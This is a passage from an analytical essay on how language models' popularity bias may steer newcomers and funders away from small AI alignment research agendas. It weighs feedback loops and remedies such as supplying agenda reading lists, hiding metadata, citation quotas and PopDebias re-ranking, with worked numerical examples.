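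Losing newcomers would matter more to the small agenda than gaining them would to the large one. If 500 newcomers each took up one suggestion, the skew would raise the largest agenda's intake from 300 to 355 and cut the smallest one's from 10 to 2. An agenda with three full-time workers could easily depend on those eight people.

### How the skew could feed back

If researchers act on a skewed recommendation, their papers join the literature that search tools index and developers use to train new models. Minority agendas then make up an even smaller share of the literature in the next model's training data.

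In a hypothetical literature of 1,000 papers, 20 come from the smallest agenda, and researchers choose the topics of the next 1,000 papers entirely from a model's suggestions. With an exponent of 1.5, about four of the new papers would belong to the smallest agenda, and its share of the combined literature would fall from 2% to 1.2%. A new model with the same exponent, trained on all 2,000 papers, would recommend that agenda only 0.2% of the time. With an exponent of 1, the agenda's expected share would stay at 2% throughout.

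However, researchers choose topics for many other reasons, including jobs, funding and what they find interesting. If only one new paper in ten followed the model's suggestions and the rest matched the existing literature, the smallest agenda's share would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. The feedback loop is therefore a serious concern only if many researchers rely on models to choose topics, or if it runs for many rounds.

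The closest test used a conventional recommender. According to Färber and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a citation recommender on real citation networks and followed its suggestions over time. Papers from the user's own field came to make up almost 95% of the recommendations. When the researchers corrected for how likely authors were to have come across each paper, that share was 82%, and the share from other fields stayed stable. This shows that such a loop can narrow recommendations, but the test was a simulation and looked at whole fields rather than small agendas. Researchers also mostly want papers from their own field, so some of the 95% may reflect what users wanted.

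### Popularity as evidence of quality

One reason not to worry about the bias is that popularity carries some information about quality, which a model would lose if it ignored popularity altogether. Researchers can tell good work from bad at least some of the time, so an agenda that attracts hundreds of them has passed more scrutiny than one that attracts three. Useful work also tends to gain attention early, which helps other people find it. Färber and colleagues mention an algorithm that ranked papers partly by the popularity of their venues and outperformed its rivals by at least 8.5%.

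But citations also reflect age, field size and venue. An agenda with 500 workers has hundreds of people who might cite a new result, while the learning-theoretic agenda has hardly anyone outside its own team. Theoretical work posted on a forum often has no citation record at all. Social media attention is no more reliable. Färber and colleagues note that in November 2021, three of the hundred papers with the most online attention had been retracted.

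Popular agendas can also produce poor results. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. That is more than four times as many as it lists for agent foundations. But it also lists a report in which a Google DeepMind team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and made research on them a lower priority.

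None of this shows that small agendas are underrated. Some are small because capable people examined them and left, and the survey has a section for agendas known to be inactive. It also links to critiques of natural abstractions and of the learning-theoretic agenda. Correcting citation counts for age, field size and venue would remove some noise, but a small agenda might still rank lower. A newcomer will usually learn more from a good critique than from raw or corrected citation counts.

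It is better to reply that, even though popular agendas are more promising on average, someone choosing a project needs to know where one more person would help most, which also depends on how many people already work on each agenda. If an agenda's progress grows with the logarithm of its workforce, an extra person adds progress in proportion to the agenda's promise divided by its size. One more person would then add more to an agenda of three people than to one of 500, as long as the smaller agenda was more than 0.6% as promising.

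That figure depends heavily on the logarithm. The first few people on a difficult mathematical problem may get nowhere, while a newcomer to a large agenda can find a supervisor, shared software and colleagues who can spot mistakes. An agenda with no promise is also worthless however few people work on it. The reply is a good reason to consider small agendas, but not to join one just because it's small.

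### Supervisors and conferences are biased too

Supervisors already recommend research directions they know, and conferences publish work that reviewers recognise. If language models have the same bias as the people they replace, they may change very little for minority research agendas.

Newcomers have many different supervisors, but many of them consult the same few models. Suppose a hundred newcomers each ask their own supervisor for advice, and two of the supervisors work on the smallest agenda and recommend it. Two newcomers hear about it. If all hundred instead ask one model whose first suggestion is always the largest agenda, none of them do. The supervisors may be just as biased on average, but their biases differ. Consulting several models wouldn't restore much of that variety if they agree as often as the frontier models that Jinadu and colleagues tested.

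Agreement can hurt a field even when each person's choice is reasonable. Färber and colleagues describe a model by Weatherall and O'Connor (2020) in which scientists tend to copy their neighbours, and this copying makes them less likely to end up taking successful actions.

One weakness of this reply is that Jinadu and colleagues measured agreement on which of ten supplied papers was best, which may be higher or lower than agreement on research agendas. Another is that human advice isn't fully independent either. In the survey, the same few funders appear under many agendas, and a change of mind at one of them could affect more careers than a chatbot does. A student in a department with no alignment researchers may also hear about more agendas from a model than from any supervisor.

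### Asking for neglected work

A user who wants unpopular suggestions can ask for them. This takes little effort and may work better than telling a model to ignore prestige, because the user specifies what to look for. In the second audit of physicist recommendations, a specific request yielded more recommendations of less prominent scientists.

Users can ask for an agenda by name only if they know it exists, so someone who has never heard of the learning-theoretic agenda won't ask how it differs from agent foundations.

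A user can ask about minority research agendas without naming one. For example, a model with web search could use a survey to answer "Which alignment agendas have fewer than ten researchers?" This doesn't help with agendas that no survey covers, or that the model can neither recall nor find. A general warning about popularity bias is a poor substitute for a specific request. Abdallah and colleagues found that such warnings, or instructions to reason step by step, improved accuracy on factual questions by only 0 to 4 percentage points when every wrong answer was more popular than the right one.

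Surveys can also be wrong about the agendas a user knows least about. A commenter on LessWrong, apparently from the company AE Studio, pointed out that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed three outputs for the company's "neglected approaches" work, all with correct links but titles that didn't exist. The review also listed a critique with an invented title and a placeholder link. The commenter suspected a language model was responsible. Three wrong titles matter more in a list of three than in a list of 44, and a reader new to the agenda would have had little chance of noticing them.

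### When the bias does harm

The bias is most harmful when a newcomer uses a model to choose a field. The newcomer can't see what is missing, the choice may last for years, and other newcomers may be getting the same answer. Still, a popular agenda offers more jobs and mentors, so newcomers might be right to choose it even if the field as a whole would benefit from a few of them choosing differently.

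Funders are in a similar position if they use a model to draw up a shortlist. An agenda with three researchers could lose its entire budget if the model leaves it out, whereas a proposal omitted from an agenda with 500 researchers would probably have close substitutes.

The bias is mostly harmless for specialists checking a literature they already know, because they will notice when a model leaves out a few relevant papers and add them. It also matters little to someone who wants the standard background for a course, since famous papers serve that purpose well.

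However, expertise doesn't always protect users from this bias. An interpretability specialist who asks whether anyone has tried an idea from decision theory is a newcomer to that literature. If the only earlier attempt is an obscure post on agent foundations, an answer skewed toward popular work could omit it, and the specialist could spend months repeating it.

### Supplying an agenda's own documents

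The simplest remedy is to give the model documents written by people who work on the agenda, so that it doesn't have to recall them. One such document is *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, a self-study list for people who want to understand or contribute to that agenda. Its compiler uses it with scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Many of the entries are academic papers on reinforcement learning, so a model may know them well without connecting them to alignment.

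No published test seems to have measured how this changes a model's advice about alignment. The nearest evidence is discouraging because models still favoured highly cited papers when Jinadu and colleagues gave them the candidate papers directly. The researchers suggest that full texts might reduce the influence of metadata by giving a model more content to judge, but they tested only titles and abstracts.

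The main drawback of giving the model a reading list from people who work on an agenda is that it introduces a different bias. These people tend to believe in the agenda, and their list is unlikely to dwell on why others left it. Users should therefore supply critiques as well. This remedy also requires knowing that the agenda exists, so it is better suited to comparing known agendas than to discovering unfamiliar ones.

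### Hiding authority metadata

Software could remove author names, venues and citation counts before a model chooses among papers. The best evidence that this might help is the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, in which swapping metadata cut the highly cited papers' share of recommendations from 52.1% to 32.5%. They didn't test hiding the metadata. If real metadata helps these papers about as much as swapped metadata hurts them, hiding it would give them roughly 42%, still well above their 30% share of the candidates. This is a rough guess, because the two effects may not be equal.

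Hiding metadata takes very little computation, but it removes useful information, such as whether a paper passed peer review or came from a group with a good record. In a tiny agenda, the author's name may also be the best clue to what a paper is about. For example, the only person listed under brainlike-AGI safety in the survey is Steve Byrnes, who draws on human social instincts for ideas about AI motivation. Software could restore the names after the model has chosen, so that the user at least knows whom to contact.

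Hiding author names also doesn't help papers that never reach the model. If a search tool returns forty papers, all from the largest agenda, the model still won't see any from the smallest.

### Reserving places for little-cited work

A search tool could reserve a fixed share of its results for papers with few citations. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues' simulation, where the correction also gave more weight to papers that authors were unlikely to have seen. There seem to be no published tests of a fixed quota with a language model that recommends research.

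Recommending more little-cited papers also means recommending more weak ones. If 80% of the highly cited papers that a tool finds are worth reading, compared with 40% of the little-cited ones, replacing a highly cited paper with a little-cited one raises the chance of a poor recommendation from 20% to 60%.

| List of ten | Useful and highly cited | Useful and little cited | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
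| No quota | 8.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Three places for little-cited papers | 5.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

On average, the user loses 2.4 useful famous papers and gains 1.2 useful obscure ones. That could be a good trade for someone who already knows the famous papers, but not for someone who needs them. Restricting the quota to relevant papers with good reviews would reduce the net loss, although reviewers have their own preferences.

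A quota for little-cited papers might also bring in mostly obscure papers on popular topics, because most papers in a large agenda are little cited too. In the four-agenda example, if every agenda has the same proportion of little-cited papers, 60% of those papers come from the largest agenda and 2% from the smallest. Three reserved places, filled at random, would then have only about a 6% chance of including a paper from the smallest agenda.

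Reserving places by agenda would solve this, but someone would have to list the agendas. A survey's categories would then determine what counts as a separate agenda, and researchers would have a reason to present a minor variation as a new one.

### Re-ranking for popularity

Re-ranking keeps the candidates but lowers the scores of popular ones. The most direct test is a method called PopDebias, which Abdallah and colleagues built for multiple-choice questions. It takes the probability that a model gives each answer and multiplies it by a weight:

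weight = 1 − b × (popularity of this answer / popularity of the most popular answer)

Here b is an estimate of how strongly popularity distorts the model's choice. The method learns from a small set of questions with known answers, then estimates b for each question from features such as the model's confidence. Finally, it rescales the results to add up to 100% and moves them closer together where the estimated bias is strong.

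Applied to research agendas, it might work like this, with b = 0.6:

| Agenda | Model's probability | Popularity | Weight | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 0.40 | 32% |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 0.76 | 37% |
| C | 20% | 0.1 | 0.94 | 31% |

The model would now recommend B instead of A. The final step, moving the probabilities closer together, would make the model recommend B less strongly but would not change the order.

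On factual questions where every wrong answer was more popular than the right one, the method raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 76.2%. When the right answer was the most popular, the average gain was 2.2 points, so the correction didn't reduce average accuracy where popularity was a good guide.

These gains are less impressive than they look. In the first setting, the right answer was always the least popular of the four, so always picking the least popular answer would have scored 100% without any factual knowledge. If the calibration questions came from the same setting, the method could have learned this pattern instead of correcting a bias. A more informative test would use a realistic mixture of questions, without labels showing which kind each one was.

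Even if the method worked on such questions, it would be hard to apply to research advice. There is no answer key for which agenda a newcomer should join, so there is nothing obvious to calibrate against. Abdallah and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, and a small alignment agenda may not have a page. Most commercial models also don't provide the probabilities the method needs.

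Choosing the strength of the correction would therefore take judgement. If the correction is too weak, the famous agendas stay on top, and if it's too strong, the model will recommend agendas merely because few people have heard of them. A developer could show the original ranking beside the new one and let the user set the strength. A newcomer could then see which agendas had moved up and read the critiques of them before choosing one.
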